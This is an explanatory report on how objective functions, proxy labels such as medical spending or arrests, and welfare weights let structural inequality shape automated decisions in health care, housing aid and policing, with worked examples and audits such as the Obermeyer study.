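# How structural inequality enters automated decision systems through objective functions and welfare metrics

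## What an automated decision system optimises, and what structural inequality is

An automated decision system is software that scores, ranks or sorts people so that an organisation can decide how to treat each of them. Banks use such systems to approve loans, hospitals to choose patients for extra care, and welfare offices to pick claims for investigation. Most are built to maximise or minimise the value of a formula called an objective function. Even if the formula has no term for race, class or sex, differences between social groups can shape its results, because the records come from people with unequal histories and because someone must choose what the formula counts and how much weight it gives each person.

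### From records to decisions

Suppose a city can help 200 tenant households a year with their rent, and 1,000 apply. It wants to reach those who would otherwise lose their homes. Nobody can know in advance which households those are, so the city's analysts use files from earlier years, before rent aid existed. The files record each household's income, rent arrears, how often it moved and its past contact with city services. They also record whether the household entered a public shelter within the next twelve months.

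The analysts choose shelter entry as the target, the recorded quantity that their model will predict. Each past household has a label y, equal to 1 if it entered a shelter and 0 if it did not. Shelter entry is only a proxy, a measurable substitute for the quantity that matters. For example, a family that has lost its home and is sleeping in a relative's living room does not appear in the shelter records. The remaining facts in the file are the inputs, x. The model is a function h that takes a household's inputs and returns a score h(x), here between 0 and 1.

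Training means searching for the function h that makes this average as small as possible:

(1/n) × [loss(h(x₁), y₁) + loss(h(x₂), y₂) + … + loss(h(xₙ), yₙ)]

Here n is the number of past households in the training records, xᵢ denotes the inputs of household i, and yᵢ denotes its label. The loss function turns the gap between score and label into a penalty, commonly the squared difference. A household that scored 0.8 and entered a shelter adds (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 to the sum, while one that scored 0.8 and stayed housed adds (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64.

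Suppose 100 past households have identical inputs, and 30 of them entered a shelter. Because their inputs are identical, the model has to give all 100 the same score. A score of 0.5 gives an average squared error of 0.25, while a score of 0.3 gives 0.21, the lowest possible. The textbook chapter *Classification*, by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, gives the general result that, under squared loss, the best possible score is the share of people with those inputs who carry the label. Real models only approximate these shares, because the number of possible combinations of inputs grows exponentially with the number of inputs, and most combinations rarely occur in the files. Even a perfect score describes a group of similar households and does not determine what will happen to any one of them.

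To turn scores into decisions, the city also needs a decision threshold, the score above which it offers aid. The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. The city should offer aid when the probability of shelter entry, multiplied by the loss from missing a household that needed help, is larger than the probability of no shelter entry, multiplied by the loss from spending a place on a household that would have managed without it. Columbia University's *Classification objectives*, a set of lecture slides, assigns a loss of c to a false alarm and 1 − c to a miss, which makes the threshold c. If the two losses are equal, the threshold is 0.5. If a miss is four times as bad as a wasted place, the threshold drops to 0.2.

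The hypothetical city has 200 places regardless of the scores, so it ranks the applicants and gives places to the top 200. If the two-hundredth household scores 0.35, the cutoff is the same as if the city had judged a miss to be a little under twice as bad as a wasted place, although nobody in the office made that judgement.

### Counting the mistakes

Before they use the model, the analysts test it on 1,000 past households they kept out of the training records. They flag the 200 with the highest scores and look up what happened to all 1,000.

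| | Entered a shelter (y = 1) | Did not (y = 0) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged for aid | 90 | 110 | 200 |
| Not flagged | 60 | 740 | 800 |
| Total | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of a group that carries the label, here 150 in 1,000, or 15%. The false positive rate is the share of people without the label who are flagged, here 110 of 850, or about 13%. The false discovery rate is the share of flagged people who do not carry the label, here 110 of 200, or 55%. Both error rates have the same numerator, the 110 wrongly flagged households. A defender of the system could therefore accurately report that it wrongly flags about one in eight of the households that stay housed, while a critic could point out, just as accurately, that more than half of its flags are wrong.

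The false discovery rate also depends on the base rate. If 300 of 1,000 households in a second group enter a shelter, and the model identifies the same share of them (60%) with the same false positive rate, its false discovery rate in that group falls to about 34%, although the model is no better at separating households that enter a shelter from those that do not.

Overall accuracy is a poor guide here. The model classifies 830 of the 1,000 test households correctly. A rule that flagged nobody would classify 850 correctly but miss all 150 households that the programme exists to help. The model misses 60 of those 150, a false negative rate of 40%. In an aid programme, the harm falls on these missed households because they don't get the money that a flag brings. In a fraud investigation, a flag brings suspicion, so the harm falls on the false positives. Interpreting an error rate therefore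 requires knowing what the organisation does to the people it flags.

Predictions are harder to test once the programme starts. If rent aid keeps a flagged household out of a shelter, the household enters next year's records with y = 0, and a naive evaluation counts it as a false positive. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan point out that the standard mathematical set-up assumes that predictions do not influence outcomes, which is often untrue in practice.

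### Adding up welfare

None of these rates measures how much good the aid does. For that, economists use a social welfare function, a rule that turns everyone's individual welfare into one ranking or number for society. A common form is a weighted sum:

W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ, or in short W = Σ wᵢuᵢ

In this formula, uᵢ is person i's welfare under the policy, and wᵢ is their welfare weight, which sets how much each unit of their gain counts. Suppose the last place in the programme would raise one household's welfare by 6 units and another's by 4. If both have a weight of 1, the household that gains 6 gets the place. If the city instead gives the other household a weight of 2, perhaps because it is much poorer, its gain counts as 8 and it gets the place.

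Many allocations are efficient, meaning that nobody can gain unless somebody else loses, and the weights placed on each person's welfare determine which of these allocations is preferred. Rosenfeld and Xu (2026) stress in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* that somebody has to choose these weights, and that setting them all to 1 is as much a value judgement as any other choice. Equal weights give aggregate utility, the sum or average of welfare, which ignores how welfare is distributed. An average loss has the same equal-weight form, with accuracy in place of welfare.

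The formula also leaves open the welfare metric, which is the unit used to measure u. A grant of 500 dollars counts the same for every household if the unit is dollars, but if the unit is nights spent out of a shelter, it may count as zero for one family and several months for another.

### Structural inequality

In *Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice*, the political theorist Iris Marion Young (2003) builds her account of structural injustice around Sandy, a tenant much like those in the city's files. Sandy is a white single mother of two who has to leave her flat because a developer has bought the building. She works as a sales clerk in a suburban mall and already spends more than three hours a day on buses. Flats near the mall cost too much, and the wait for a housing subsidy is about two years. She spends her savings on a car so that she can live further out and finds a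 one-bedroom flat, but the landlord wants three months' rent as a deposit. She no longer has the money and now faces homelessness.

Sandy has done nothing wrong. Nor, as far as the story goes, has the letting agent, who went out of his way for her, or the landlord, whose deposit rule is typical. Young also denies that Sandy's situation is merely bad luck, because a city with this kind of housing market will predictably have too few decent cheap homes. She attributes it to the normal actions of many renters, home buyers, lenders, developers, zoning officials and transport planners. Their past decisions produced rules, expectations, roads and rail lines that limit what anyone in Sandy's position can do next. Some of these effects are self-reinforcing. When people move to the suburbs because they expect to be safer and more comfortable there, shops and good schools follow them, and the districts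 they left lose resources.

Young calls the harms that result from such processes structural injustices. Her later book *Responsibility for Justice* (2011) says more precisely that social processes put large groups "under systematic threat of domination or deprivation" while widening the opportunities of others, a passage Jonathan Wolff quotes in *What Is Structural Injustice?* (2024), a collection edited by Browne and McKeown. Wolff separates three steps that are easily confused. A social structure has to exist, it has to lead to harm, and the harm has to be an injustice, which is not always the case. When millions of shoppers go online, many shopkeepers lose income through nobody's fault, but those who still make a decent profit may not have suffered an injustice.

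Structural inequality is the wider and more descriptive term. It covers lasting differences between social groups in resources, treatment and power, produced by institutions and ordinary practices, whether or not anyone intends them. Showing that a given inequality is also unjust takes a further argument.

Maeve McKeown thinks that Young's account assigns too little responsibility to powerful people. In her chapter "Pure, Avoidable, and Deliberate Structural Injustice" (2024), she calls a structural injustice pure when nobody intends it, nobody could foresee it and nobody can remedy it. She doubts that many real cases qualify. An injustice is avoidable when it is foreseeable and agents who could remedy it fail to do so. Her example is housing deprivation, which governments could remedy by paying for tenants' lawyers or issuing rent vouchers, and landlords by charging less. An injustice is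 deliberate when powerful agents who could remedy it perpetuate it because they benefit from it. Her example is sweatshop labour, which clothing multinationals perpetuate by lobbying and by writing lax standards for themselves. Young held that people who take part in a structural injustice share a responsibility to change it without being to blame, whereas McKeown assigns moral responsibility to the agents behind the avoidable and deliberate kinds.

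Bufacchi (2024), in *Where is the injustice in structural injustice?*, objects that McKeown leaves "injustice" undefined and says too little about intention, which her category of deliberate injustice depends on. McKeown's chapter does call structures unjust when they result in the oppression or domination of certain groups, but that mostly moves the question to what counts as oppression. The distinction between avoidable and deliberate injustice is still useful for automated systems, because it depends on what an organisation could foresee and change, which an outsider can often find out. If the city's ranking passes over one district for reasons nobody could have foreseen, the city is not at fault in McKeown's sense. If an audit has shown the pattern and the city can correct it but leaves the system as it is, the harm becomes avoidable. Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*,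 already apply the category of avoidable injustice to the standard tests on which developers compare AI models. They assume that nobody set up those tests to do harm, and argue that the well-funded laboratories could change them.

### Prejudice and statistical bias

Individual prejudice is a fact about a person's attitudes or conduct. Structural racism is different from personal bigotry, however widespread that bigotry is (Estlund 2020, draft). Young's *Five Faces of Oppression* (reprinted in 2014) traces structural oppression to the often unconscious assumptions of well-meaning people and to the ordinary working of bureaucracies and markets, and she concludes that replacing the rulers or passing a few new laws will not end it. Prejudice can contribute to structural inequality, but gaps between groups may outlast it. Zhang and Hosoi (2024), in *Structural Interventions and the Dynamics of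 Inequality*, list four possible explanations for gaps that persist after discrimination has become illegal: differences in preferences and behaviour, subconscious bias among decision-makers, past harm that nobody has repaired, and present-day systems that work against some groups. Their definition of structural injustice covers the last two, neither of which requires a biased official.

Statisticians use "bias" in another sense, to mean that an estimate's average differs from the true value. Suppose that 10% of households in the north of the invented city and 20% in the south enter a shelter, and that the model's scores average 0.10 in the north and 0.20 in the south. The scores are then correct on average in both districts. If the southern rate is higher because planners once routed the rail line elsewhere and southern landlords demand larger deposits, the scores accurately measure the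 result of that history, and more data would not remove the difference. Conversely, a model that scored every household 0.05 too high would be statistically biased, but the ranking would not change.

The effect of an accurate score on people depends on how it is used. In the rent programme, more aid goes to the south as a result. A lender with an equally accurate forecast of missed payments would refuse more southern applicants, who would then have less chance to build credit or own a home.

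### Where inequality can enter

The city's procedure has several points where existing inequality can affect who gets help, and systems that learn their objective from people's ratings have one more.

1. The choice of target. If the analysts predicted past spending on a household instead of shelter entry, families who had trouble getting services would appear to need little.
2. The labels. Police officers, caseworkers and investigators produce many of the records that models predict, and they tend to find more where they look harder.
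3. The inputs. Deleting race from the file need not remove it, since Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan show that many inputs, each only slightly related to group membership, can together predict it well.
4. The average in the training objective. A group with few households in the records contributes few terms to the sum, so large errors on its members may barely raise the total.
5. The threshold and the costs behind it. An organisation may count its own losses and leave out those of the people it turns away.
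6. Fairness constraints, which are conditions that limit how far a chosen statistic may differ between groups. They change who gets what, and the people they are meant to protect do not always gain.
7. The welfare metric. Where a group already has lower incomes or shorter lives, counting benefits in income or life-years can make help for its members look less valuable.
8. A learned objective. Developers of language models often train a separate model on people's ratings and then optimise its output, so the choice of raters and the way of combining their judgements can set welfare weights that nobody has written down.

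## Choosing what to predict: spending as a stand-in for need

Many American health systems run care-management programmes that give patients with complicated illnesses extra primary care appointments and attention from dedicated nurses. These programmes are expensive, so health systems use software to find the patients who need them most. Databases don't record need directly, but insurers record what each patient cost, and developers commonly train their models to predict future medical spending.

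Spending is a reasonable guide to sickness among people who all get care when they are ill. But if one group gets less care for the same illness, a model can predict everyone's spending correctly and still rank patients' needs in the wrong order. This is label choice bias, the disadvantage a group suffers when a model predicts a proxy whose relation to the real aim differs between groups.

### How an accurate forecast misranks patients

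Suppose two patients have the same four chronic conditions, equally severe. The first lives close to a hospital, sees specialists and will cost 10,000 dollars next year. The second works irregular shifts a long bus ride from the nearest clinic, misses some appointments and will cost 8,000. A care programme admits everyone with predicted spending above 9,000. Even if a model predicts both figures to the dollar, the programme will admit the first patient and reject the second, although both have the same need for care.

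Now suppose spending is 2,500 dollars per condition for people in the first patient's position and 2,000 for people in the second's. The first group reaches the cutoff at 3.6 conditions and the second at 4.5, so people in the second group must have 25% more conditions to reach the same dollar cutoff.

A patient's cost is C = s × H, where H is the number of conditions the patient has and s is spending per condition, which differs between groups. Patients with an accurately predicted cost of r have r/s conditions, so two groups with equal scores have equal need only if s is the same in both. Such a score is calibrated for cost, meaning that patients with the same score go on to cost the same on average, whichever group they belong to. It cannot also be calibrated for need while s differs between the groups.

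Predicting spending more accurately can make the ranking worse. Suppose an early version of the model has no input that distinguishes the two patients, and that the two kinds of patient are equally common. Under squared loss, its best score for both is the average, 9,000. Each score is off by 1,000 dollars, but the model correctly ranks the patients equally. If the developer then adds missed appointments as an input, the errors fall to zero and the second patient drops below the cutoff. Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024), in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, make the general point that improving a model's calibration on a biased proxy, for instance by fitting a separate model to each group, can directly introduce unfairness on the true outcome. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, advise leaving out an input if, given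 the others, it is correlated with the proxy in one direction and with the true outcome in the other. Missed appointments would qualify if the patients who miss them cost less and are sicker.

### The care-management algorithm

Outside researchers can rarely examine how a commercial algorithm works. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) had access to the scores, inputs and objective of one in use, along with the patients' later records. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score roughly 200 million people a year in the United States.

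The data covered insured primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, of whom 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as White. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs but not race, to predict each patient's total medical spending in the following year. The health system automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile of the score for its care-management programme, and it asked primary care doctors to consider those above the 55th.

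The researchers' main measure of health was the number of active chronic conditions each patient had. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 and White patients had 3.8, a difference of 26%. This count depends partly on what doctors have diagnosed, but laboratory results and vital signs also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had more severe hypertension, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol. Using earlier trials and long-term studies, the researchers calculated that the difference in blood pressure implied a 7.6% difference in mortality, and the difference in blood sugar implied a 30% difference.

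The algorithm predicted spending well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients later cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. The disparity arose because less was spent on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The difference averaged $1,801 a year, or $1,144 if the comparison also holds the specific illnesses constant. This gap is not visible in the raw averages, since Black patients in the sample cost more per year than White patients ($8,442 against $7,540) but were also considerably sicker, with an average of 1.90 active conditions against 1.20.

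Lack of insurance cannot explain the gap, because everyone in the sample was insured. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty makes care harder to reach, through distance, transport, work and childcare, and that race can affect care directly, through discrimination or mistrust. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a White doctor, in which patients with a Black doctor took up significantly more of the recommended preventive care. It is not possible to tell from the hospital data how much of the 1,801 dollars is due to each cause. The ranking does not depend on the cause, because anything that lowers spending at a given level of illness lowers the score.

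The study's most quoted result, which comes from a simulation, is that removing the bias would raise the Black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers compared White patients just above the cutoff with Black patients just below it, swapped them whenever the Black patient had more chronic conditions, and continued until the patients at the cutoff were equally sick. The 46.5% therefore describes a ranking with no racial gap in health at the cutoff, not the output of a retrained model. It would be hard for a real model to match because the swaps use conditions that patients turned out to have, which a model has to predict.

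The researchers also trained three new models in the same way, without race as an input, and changed only the label. They held back a third of the data from training and tested each model on it. The table shows how much of each outcome the 3% of patients with the highest predicted risk accounted for, and what share of those patients were Black.

| Label | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Active chronic conditions | Black share of those selected |
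|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Avoidable costs here are those from emergency visits and hospital stays. The Black share nearly doubles from the first row to the last, even though all three models predict all three outcomes reasonably well and a developer could defend any of the labels as a measure of who would benefit.

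Total spending was a poor label even for the aim of saving money, so the problem was not only the hospital's aim. Care management mostly works by preventing the acute crises that put people in hospital, and it increases spending on primary care and help at home. A hospital that cared only about money would therefore want to find avoidable costs, and the model trained on total costs finds fewer of them than the model trained on avoidable costs. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that cutting costs was part of the aim and call the maker's choice of label reasonable. It was also the industry norm. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten widely used algorithms, it judged them by how well they predicted cost.

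Doctors have the final say and can correct the score, but they hardly did. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, a difference that chance could easily produce (P = 0.83). Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each band of scores would have given 26.9%.

The researchers contacted the algorithm's maker, which repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The maker and the researchers then replaced future cost with an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost, keeping the sample, inputs and training procedure the same. The excess fell to 7,758 conditions, a reduction of 84%.

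### Diagnosed diabetes and measured diabetes

A medical label can fail in the same way as a financial one. American guidance on type 2 diabetes recommends a blood test only for people at appreciable risk, and according to one analysis, a typical patient benefits from the test once their chance of having the disease reaches 1.5%. A doctor's diagnosis is the easiest label to find for a model that estimates this chance.

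Suppose 2% of people in each of two groups have diabetes, and doctors have diagnosed 80% of the cases in one group and 60% in the other. A model that predicts diagnosis perfectly gives the groups average risks of 1.6% and 1.2%. A testing cutoff of 1.5% would then include the first group and exclude the second, even though a larger share of the second group has undiagnosed diabetes.

Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) show a version of this with real records in *Designing Equitable Algorithms*. They used data on about 18,000 adults from the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey, a US government survey that asked people whether a doctor had ever diagnosed them with diabetes and also gave everyone a blood test. They trained a model to predict diagnosis alone from age, body mass index and race or ethnicity, then compared its scores with a fuller label that counted anyone with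 either a diagnosis or a positive blood test. The scores were too low for every group, and furthest below the fuller label for Black, Asian and Hispanic people.

Including race as an input did not prevent the error, because the model could use it only to match each group's rate of diagnosis. Unequal access to care is probably part of the explanation. Black patients see primary care doctors less often than White patients with the same health-related characteristics, so doctors have fewer chances to diagnose them. This is a particular problem for a screening tool, which is meant to find people with unnoticed disease, because the training label marks those people as healthy.

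A label can also be too narrow. The Framingham Risk Score, an early tool for deciding who should take cholesterol-lowering drugs, predicted coronary heart disease, and did so reasonably well for Black patients. However, *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms* (Coots, Linn and colleagues, 2024) recounts that Black people had higher rates of heart failure, which the score did not count, so it could understate their overall cardiovascular risk. Researchers later widened the target to include heart failure, stroke and peripheral artery disease. The problem could arise even without missed diagnoses, because the developers had chosen one disease to stand for several and the omitted ones were more common in one group.

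### Why accuracy and calibration checks miss it

Developers normally test a model on held-out records from the same database as the training records, and they compare its scores with the same column it learned to predict. If that column holds spending, the test can only reveal errors in predicting spending. The invented city's test has the same limit, so it counts the decision not to flag a family sleeping in a relative's living room as correct.

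Checking each group separately does not help if the checks use the same cost column. In the two-patient example, a cost audit finds zero error for both groups. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021), in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, consider mismeasured proxies harder to detect than other sources of algorithmic bias, and this example gives good reason to agree. A lack of data on a minority group, for instance, will usually show up as larger errors for that group, whereas a biased label may not produce any error that the developer can see.

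Health records can reveal errors that spending data hide, though an average can still conceal them. Obermeyer's team released a synthetic version of their patient data because the originals are confidential. Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) audited this version in November 2026 in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* They first converted the commercial cost score into a predicted number of chronic conditions. The average prediction was close, at 1.35 conditions compared with 1.36 observed. They then sorted the records into five groups of patients with similar predictors of illness. In the sickest large group, mostly people with hypertension and many earlier conditions, the prediction was too low by 0.78 conditions. In the four healthier groups it was too high by between 0.19 and 0.72, so the errors cancelled in the overall average.

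Across all patients, the score understated Black patients' illness by 0.65 conditions more than White patients'. Part of this gap arose because the score was too low for both races in the hypertension group, which included 49% of Black patient-years (a patient-year is one person's records for one year) but only 33% of White ones. Within that group, there was still a racial gap of 0.61 conditions. Raising scores by the same amount for all very sick patients would help with the part of the gap that came from the group's makeup, but would leave the gap within the group.

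Modenesi and colleagues also compared two models that differed only in their label. Predicting chronic conditions instead of cost left an overall Black–White gap of 0.13 conditions and no detectable gap within any of the five groups. It also removed a disparity between women and men, which the 2019 study had not set out to examine. The cost model had overestimated women's illness relative to men's by 0.73 conditions, so a programme using it would have favoured women over equally sick men. The data are synthetic, so the gaps may differ in size among the original patients, but the comparison shows how one label can favour some groups and disadvantage others.

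### Changing the target

The most direct remedy is to predict something closer to the real aim. Obermeyer and colleagues stress that this requires no special fairness technique, since the training procedure can stay the same. But building a better label takes people who know the field well and have suitable records.

An organisation that also cares about cost is more likely to accept a combined target, but how much the target helps depends on the weights. If each condition in the earlier two-patient example is valued at 2,250 dollars, midway between the two spending rates, both patients have a health value of 9,000. An index that weights health and spending equally then gives the first patient 9,500 and the second 8,500. This halves the gap from 2,000 to 1,000, but with the cutoff at 9,000 the second patient is still turned away. The maker's 84% reduction is a large improvement, but it also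 measures a gap, the average gap in illness at equal scores. It does not measure how many patients on the wrong side of the cutoff would have moved across it.

California's *Welfare and Institutions Code* requires risk algorithms in Medi-Cal, the state's public insurance for people on low incomes, to reduce racial and other biases by considering "disease burden relative to utilization" and risk factors beyond cost and past use of services. The state's Department of Health Care Services (DHCS) published the first account of its new statewide algorithm in July 2025, according to DHCS's *RSST Transparency Executive Summary*. A longer account, DHCS's *Risk Stratification, Segmentation, and Tiering Transparency Document* (2026), followed in August 2026. For adults, the system uses five models instead of a single cost forecast. Two predict adverse events in physical and behavioural health, two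 predict underuse of services in the same areas, and one predicts social risk. A member's overall tier is the highest any model assigns, so a low score for hospital visits cannot cancel a high score for missing needed care.

People who stay away from doctors look healthy under a cost label, but this algorithm can put them at the top of the list because of their absence. DHCS reports that underuse is a significant reason for high-risk status, particularly among adults, and that the algorithm identifies people whom existing tools would have missed, many of whom went on to have one of the predicted outcomes. More than half of the adults in the high-risk tier had such an outcome within a year. However, the tier included only 23% of all the adults who did, partly because the state wanted no more than about 10% of members in it. As of August 2026, DHCS had not yet decided on formal adoption, so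 it is not yet known whether the new targets will change who gets care.

Whatever target a developer chooses, someone has to check it against a measure of the real aim that was kept out of training. *RISED* (2026), a framework for evaluating medical decision tools before hospitals use them, sets three requirements for this measure. It must not be a function of the training label or the features behind that label, a clinician must be able to defend it as a measure of need rather than service use, and it must come from outside the model's own data pipeline. If no available measure qualifies, the audit is treated as informative only, and the model neither passes nor fails. These requirements are demanding because, for example, a developer who has switched to predicting chronic conditions can no longer use the count of chronic conditions as the independent check.

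An audit that finds a difference between groups is stronger evidence than one that finds none. Mhasawade and colleagues show that if the second measure depends on group membership only through true need, and it differs between groups at equal scores, then true need must differ as well. Finding no difference is reassuring only if the measure is known to track need closely, because a noisy measure can hide a real gap.

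Developers can do some of this checking before they deploy a model. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) proposes a metric, AEquity, for comparing groups in a dataset under different labels. Among high-risk patients, Black and White patients differed by 0.47 on this metric when the label was total cost, but did not differ significantly when it was active chronic conditions. Among lower-risk patients, significant racial differences remained, so a label that appears unbiased in one part of the population may still be biased in another.

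### When the better measure also depends on access

Chronic conditions enter a patient's record when somebody diagnoses them. Suppose doctors have recorded all four of the first patient's conditions but only three of the second's. A model that predicts recorded conditions perfectly still ranks the second patient lower. The relative gap is also wider than in the cost model, because the second patient scores 75% as high as the first (3 against 4) rather than 80% (8,000 against 10,000). Whether a health label improves on a cost label therefore depends on whether spending or diagnosis falls further short for the group that gets less care. At the hospital in the 2019 study, the laboratory results make it likely that the health label was better. If doctors there missed more illness among Black patients, the reported difference of 4.8 against 3.8 conditions would be too small.

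California's underuse models have a milder form of this problem. They identify people likely to go without recommended care despite known health risks, but insurers learn of these risks mostly through a person's earlier contact with a doctor.

A count of conditions also gives every condition the same weight, so an underactive thyroid counts as much as kidney failure. In Obermeyer's sample, an underactive thyroid was more common among White patients (9% against 5%), while kidney failure (7% against 3%) and diabetes with complications (7% against 2%) were more common among Black patients. Weighting conditions by severity would require someone to choose the weights, and it would change the ranking again, probably in Black patients' favour.

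The programme should go to the patients it would help most, and even a perfect measure of sickness would not be enough to identify them. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that identifying them is a causal question, which requires estimating how each patient would fare with and without the programme. Health systems instead assume that the sickest patients would benefit most, but an extra appointment may not help some very sick patients, and some less sick ones may need only a nurse to sort out their medication.

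Outcomes such as death and physical measurements such as blood oxygen depend less on a doctor's judgement, but they can still be biased. In the data behind one American Heart Association score for heart failure, Black patients were less likely than others to die in hospital. Coots and colleagues suggest this may be because patients who had already seen a cardiologist were more likely to be admitted to the cardiology service, so the Black patients in the data may have been those with unusually good access to care. Pulse oximeters, the clips that estimate blood oxygen through the skin, vary in accuracy with skin characteristics, and *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* lists them among the sources of systematic racial error in health records.

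The diabetes survey largely avoided the access problem because it tested everyone who took part, whether or not they had a doctor. A hospital could similarly invite a random sample of its registered patients for examination, including those who never book an appointment, and check its scores against the results. That would cost money and still miss people who are not registered anywhere, but it would measure need without relying on who had already managed to get care.

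## Labels produced by police, caseworkers and fraud investigators

An arrest record shows that police arrested someone. It is weaker evidence about crime, because police never learn of most drug use and sometimes arrest the wrong person. Findings of welfare fraud and decisions to put a child in foster care also record what an institution did, and a model trained on such records predicts what the institution will do next. People who get more attention from police and investigators look worse behaved than others who do the same things, whereas in the health examples, patients who got less attention from doctors looked healthier than they were.

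### Conduct and detection

For an institution that never accuses the innocent,

recorded rate = true rate × probability of detection

Suppose 10% of people in each of two districts use illegal drugs. Police detect 20% of the users in the east and 40% in the west, where they patrol more. The recorded rates are then 2% and 4%. A model that predicts arrests perfectly gives people in the west twice the score, and a test against held-out arrest records shows no error.

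Arrest records can also exaggerate a real difference in conduct. If 15% of people in the west use drugs, the recorded rate there is 6%, so the records show a threefold difference when the true difference is 1.5-fold. Wrongful arrests widen the recorded gap further. If conduct is equal but police also arrest 1% of the non-users in the west, the recorded rate there rises from 4% to 4.9%.

Dividing the recorded rate of an offence by the probability of detection would give the true rate, but nobody can work out that probability from arrest records alone. A recorded rate of 4% is equally consistent with 10% of people offending and 40% of them being detected, or 20% offending and 20% of them being detected. Distinguishing between these cases requires an outside measure, such as a survey of drug use or checks on people chosen at random.

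Records can differ greatly from actual conduct. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) compares the Oakland neighbourhood with the most recorded incidents to another picked at random. Police recorded 609 incidents in the first and 7 in the second, a ratio of 87. Estimated daily drug use, based on public health surveys, was 3.69 incidents in the first and 2.36 in the second, a ratio of about 1.6.

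### When predictions direct the next search

When police patrol where a model forecasts crime, the crimes they find there become labels for the next forecast. Ensign and colleagues studied this feedback loop with an urn model, a standard tool in probability theory. One officer covers two neighbourhoods, A and B. The urn holds red balls for A and black balls for B, in proportion to the crimes recorded so far, and each day the colour of a randomly drawn ball determines where the officer goes. The ball then goes back in the urn, along with another of the same colour if the officer finds a crime. Ensign and colleagues assume that the officer finds crime at the true local rate, which is charitable to the police, and that nobody records crime in the other neighbourhood that day.

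When crime is equally common in A and B, the share of red balls settles at a random value rather than at one half. The distribution of that value depends only on the balls in the urn at the start. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every split is equally likely. Even after decades of patrols, the officer could be unable to tell from the records that the neighbourhoods have equal crime.

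Now suppose the officer finds crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. If the urn holds n_A red and n_B black balls, the chance that the next added ball is black is

0.11 × n_B / (0.10 × n_A + 0.11 × n_B)

When the urn holds equal numbers of each color, 52.4% of new balls are black, which is also the share of patrols B should get if police time should match crime. But the new balls raise B's share of the urn, so the officer goes there more often. By the time 90% of the balls in the urn are black, 90.8% of new balls are black. B's share settles only at 100%, so the officer ends up in B every day, even though the two areas' crime rates differ by only one percentage point.

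Residents also report crimes, wherever the officer is. If reports and police discoveries carry equal weight, and residents report at the true local rate, the paper's formula gives B a long-run share of about 53.6%, close to the correct figure. So the runaway result applies mainly to offences that police discover for themselves, such as drug possession, and much less to burglary, which victims have reason to report. But the distortion grows as the difference between the true rates increases, and real reporting is uneven.

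The urn was meant to explain a result from a year earlier, when Kristian Lum and William Isaac simulated the use of PredPol, a commercial policing program, to find drug crime in Oakland. PredPol used mathematics developed to model earthquake aftershocks. Each recorded incident raises the forecast for its area, and the effect fades with time. Its only inputs were past incidents. Lum and Isaac gave it Oakland's police records and used health surveys to build a synthetic population of likely drug users. As the simulated police followed the forecasts and added the crimes they found to the data, the program kept sending them back to the same neighbourhoods, and its forecasts moved away from the survey-based estimates of drug use.

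Ensign and colleagues then ran PredPol for a simulated year, 300 times. Its forecasts varied widely between runs instead of settling on the correct ratio, and adding residents' reports did not fix this. They propose discarding some discoveries before they enter the program. Suppose crime is equal in A and B, and the officer spends 90 days in A and 10 in B, finding 9 crimes and 1. Keeping 10% of A's records and 90% of B's leaves an expected 0.9 for each. In the simulations, this brought the forecasts close to the correct ratio. But the correction depends on officers finding crime at the true rate wherever they go. If they search more people per hour in one neighbourhood, its records stay inflated even after filtering.

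The product these simulations describe is no longer on sale. The Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol in April 2020, and Santa Cruz banned predictive policing two months later. The company renamed itself Geolitica and closed at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, a police-technology firm that already owned the rival program HunchLab, took over parts of the business, so forecasting by place has continued under other names. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that predict a person's risk of offending solely from profiling or personality traits, but the ban does not cover forecasts about places.

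### Re-arrest as a target

American judges use risk scores to help decide whom to release before trial, and parole boards use them to help decide whom to release from prison. The scores are meant to estimate the chance of a new crime, but developers generally train and test the models on new arrests or charges, because there is no record of the crimes that police missed. As in the east and west example, two people with the same chance of reoffending will get different scores if police watch one of their neighbourhoods more closely and the model's inputs reflect this.

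The best-known audit had to use the same kind of record. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a commercial risk score. According to a summary by Lighthouse Reports, a European investigative newsroom, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to be labelled high-risk and then not reoffend. "Not reoffend" here can only mean that the authorities recorded no new offence. A score generally cannot equalise every error rate when recorded reoffending rates differ between groups, and unequal detection also distorts the error rates themselves.

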